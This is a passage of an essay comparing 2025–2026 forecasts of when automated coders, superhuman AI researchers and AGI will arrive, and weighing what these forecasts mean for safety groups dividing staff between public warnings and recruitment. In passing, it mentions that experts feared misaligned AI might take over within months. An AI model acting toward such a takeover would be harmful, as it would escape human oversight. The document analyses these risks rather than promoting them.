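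Wiblin later said this might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By the time it came out, programmers were discovering that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish long projects on its own. The safety group Redwood Research then found that the cost of AI work on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3 percent of the human cost, so Wiblin withdrew much of what he'd said about expense. By July 2026 he had shortened his timeline by about a year. The Metaculus forecast had also moved partway back by late that month, to October 2032.

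Measured AI progress was much steadier than people's expectations of it. Wiblin noted that Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks had climbed at a roughly constant pace since September 2024, faster than before, even in the months when people were pessimistic about progress. An organization that changed strategy with every swing in expectations might have dropped recruitment in the spring of 2025, restarted it in the autumn and dropped it again in January, and a program that takes five years to train people could not survive those interruptions.

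Helen Toner told Obsolete that AGI had long seemed many decades away, and that most people in the field now think it is between a few years and 20 years away. Two years' movement on Metaculus is small compared with that change.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because new measurements led him to think METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also changed his judgment of what the measurements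 meant. After Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up a programmer. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made a programmer 2 times as fast, and that an automated coder would require 20 times. He thought the gain, measured as the speed multiple minus 1, doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for an automated coder.

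A METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by about a year, and starting from 1.04 by almost two. Both estimates assume the doubling time stays at five months, a figure Kokotajlo chose partly by deferring to colleagues who expected slower growth than Anthropic's staff surveys implied.

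Each full forecast combined several methods with the forecaster's own judgment. Kokotajlo gave an even chance of an automated coder by November 2027 and a 90 percent chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland's corresponding dates were January 2030 and 2070, and Brendan Halstead's were January 2029 and January 2050. The three share a model and talk to each other constantly, yet their 90 percent dates differed by as much as about forty years.

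In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds again. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

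In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

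Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for this. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The report covered only one company. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

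Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration was self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gave superintelligence within a year. But Zvi Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and asked why so many people had needed to hear from METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves.

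These forecasts changed what some people wanted to do. Christiano had defended company safety policies in 2023, when others were demanding an immediate stop. By November 2026 he expected very rapid progress soon, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Wiblin had declined to sign the pause letter in 2023, but in July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down nearly outweighed the drawbacks. Both are clearer examples of shorter timelines changing a person's strategy than anything the organizations published in 2023. But they came more than three years later and were based on evidence that didn't exist when MIRI made its choice.

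### An expert median of 2050

A few months before METR's report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when they expected AGI. Their median date was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score AGI forecasts. For the survey, AGI meant a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals across non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The survey closed in May, so its respondents hadn't seen the evidence that changed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts in November.

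The panel's 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and 2050 was the date by which this was as likely as not, if it happened at all. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of recognized AGI by 2050, rather than 50 percent.

For *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panelists would later say that AI had followed a rapid path by 2030, and the average answer was 23 percent. This doesn't mean the experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, because an expert who is certain that progress will be rapid might still expect most of her colleagues to deny it. Readers in the forum discussion objected to how the institute had reported the result, and it corrected the wording.

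According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the same panel gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would complete METR's eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. So the typical expert expected AGI about twenty years after that. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on political and economic questions, expected AI to reach the eight-hour milestone in 2028.

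Forecasts of faster AI progress have recently been more accurate than slower ones, at least over short periods. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own predictions were also too slow.

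This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but it doesn't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected very advanced AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away, disagree largely about whether high scores will lead to automated research and wider changes in society. Two forecasters can therefore both predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by thirty years about when AGI will arrive.

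### Dates that measure different things

The forecasters were mostly predicting different events under different conditions.

| Forecasters | When asked | What arrives | Even chance by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | The same | 2047 | The same |
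| MIRI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AGI as a Metaculus question defined it | About 2032 | None stated |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2026 | A demanding version of AGI | November 2033 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | AGI recognized before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
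| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

An automated coder could arrive years before a machine that does every job, so Kokotajlo's 2027 and the researchers' 2047 could both be right. Some forecasts can't be checked because they don't define what they predict. Lee points out that the widely read *State of AI Report*, for example, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without explaining what would count as AGI.

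The respondents differ too. Researchers at MIRI and forecasters who specialize in AGI mostly chose their work because they take the subject seriously, while the AI Impacts sample included many people who had probably given it little thought. Some forecasters also want their dates to influence people. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, changed his forecast from five to ten years away in December 2025 to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. He acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well believe the date, but listeners can't assume he gave it without regard to its effect on them.

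### What safety leaders wanted in 2026

Timelines and preferred strategy are somewhat correlated among people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 people from an invitation-only summit on existential risk allowed the organizers to publish their answers to a survey. The median year by which they expected an even chance of AI that could automate more than 90 percent of jobs was 2033. Those who gave 2032 or earlier leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially toward spending less.

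But that comparison concerns how much to spend on a danger, not how to talk about it. When respondents chose which kinds of work deserved many more resources, advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15 percent chose technical safety research. The organizers didn't split these answers by timeline, so it's unclear whether respondents with short timelines favored advocacy more. Fear may also come before the forecast, because people who already fear misaligned AI may pay more attention to forecasts that make it seem near.

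The attendees didn't treat advocacy as a replacement for recruitment. In essays they wrote for the event, they broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people was holding the field back more than a shortage of money. One critic thought the organizers had invited people with similar views and then recommended essays that reinforced them, so the attendees' answers shouldn't be taken to represent the whole movement. But they show that leaders who expected AGI within about seven years could want both more advocacy and more recruits.

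### Which forecasts count against slow recruitment

Suppose a program starts in late 2026 and produces its first capable researcher seven years later. On Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance that automated coders will not have arrived by then is less than 10 percent, so the program is a poor bet. On Lifland's August forecast, the chance is between 10 and 50 percent, and a cheap program might still be worthwhile. For someone who accepts the expert panel's forecast of 2050, slow recruitment is still a good bet. The forecasts of November 2026 would be a strong reason against the program, but an equally strong reason against an ordinary treaty campaign, which may take longer than seven years.

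Very short timelines favor explicit warnings only if somebody can act on those warnings within months. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they would no longer apply if a warning succeeded in slowing it.

Few people can be sure which of these forecasts to believe, so a movement has a reason to prepare for more than one. Suppose it has ten staff, that warnings help only if AGI comes within seven years, and that recruitment helps only if it comes later. Suppose also that each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that four people achieve twice as much as one. The best division then depends on the chance of early arrival:

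| Chance of AGI within 7 years | Staff on warnings | Staff on recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 0.1 |

MIRI's median of nine years implies about a 42 percent chance of AGI within seven years on the simple curve, close to the second row. At 40 percent, dividing the staff does about 20 percent more good than putting all ten on recruitment. Dividing them stops being the best choice only when the forecast is nearly certain one way or the other. This result depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If the tenth person achieved as much as the first, the movement should put everyone on whichever work looked even slightly better.

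The example treats the two kinds of work as equally valuable and independent. MIRI doubted that recruits would solve alignment, which would be a reason to move its staff toward warnings whatever the forecast date. But if a predicted date passed without the event, advocates might lose credibility and find it harder to recruit, which would be a reason to move people away from warnings. Some work, such as recruiting experienced researchers, helps in both cases.

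Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026, though he thought superintelligence in 2027 was a real possibility. He wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it counts on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. MIRI can campaign for a halt while 80,000 Hours looks for recruits, so no single organization has to do both. A researcher who has no patience for public campaigns can still answer a professor's questions about robustness.
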